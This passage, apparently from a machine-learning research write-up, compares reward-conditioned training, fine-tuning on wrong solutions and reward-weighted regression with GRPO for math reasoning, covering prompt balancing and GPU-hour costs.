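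Conditioning instead teaches the model what wrong answers look like. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes earlier methods that mark wrong solutions with a prefix, and cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random errors. Wrong solutions can also contain good steps. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 19,000 wrong solutions from a reasoning dataset beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67 percentage points on a 2024 mathematics competition. It still trailed a model trained on the same number of correct solutions by 5–10% across benchmarks. No one has tested whether a prefix would let a model use the good steps without copying the errors, and so close part of the gap with GRPO.

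Prompt selection is the easiest of the three to reproduce. Chaudhry's curated set removed some prompts, but the imbalance between easy and hard ones remained among the rest. Giving every prompt the same total weight would have raised the hard prompts' share of the mixed data from 7% to about 31%. Reward-weighted regression gives prompts equal total weight when the trainer divides by the normaliser and drops prompts with no correct answer. Conditioning would need a similar balance among the examples tagged high.

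Even if the weights were balanced, they would stay fixed as the model improved. On the mixed prompts, the share of GRPO groups in which every sample got the same reward rose from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% at the end, so the set of useful prompts kept changing.

Several of the missing comparisons need no new sampling. Chaudhry's 19,200 scored answers to the mixed prompts could train a filter with a cap per prompt, a model with negative weights and a reward-conditioned model. If training time grows with the number of answers, using all of them would take about 17 GPU hours, compared with 27 for GRPO.
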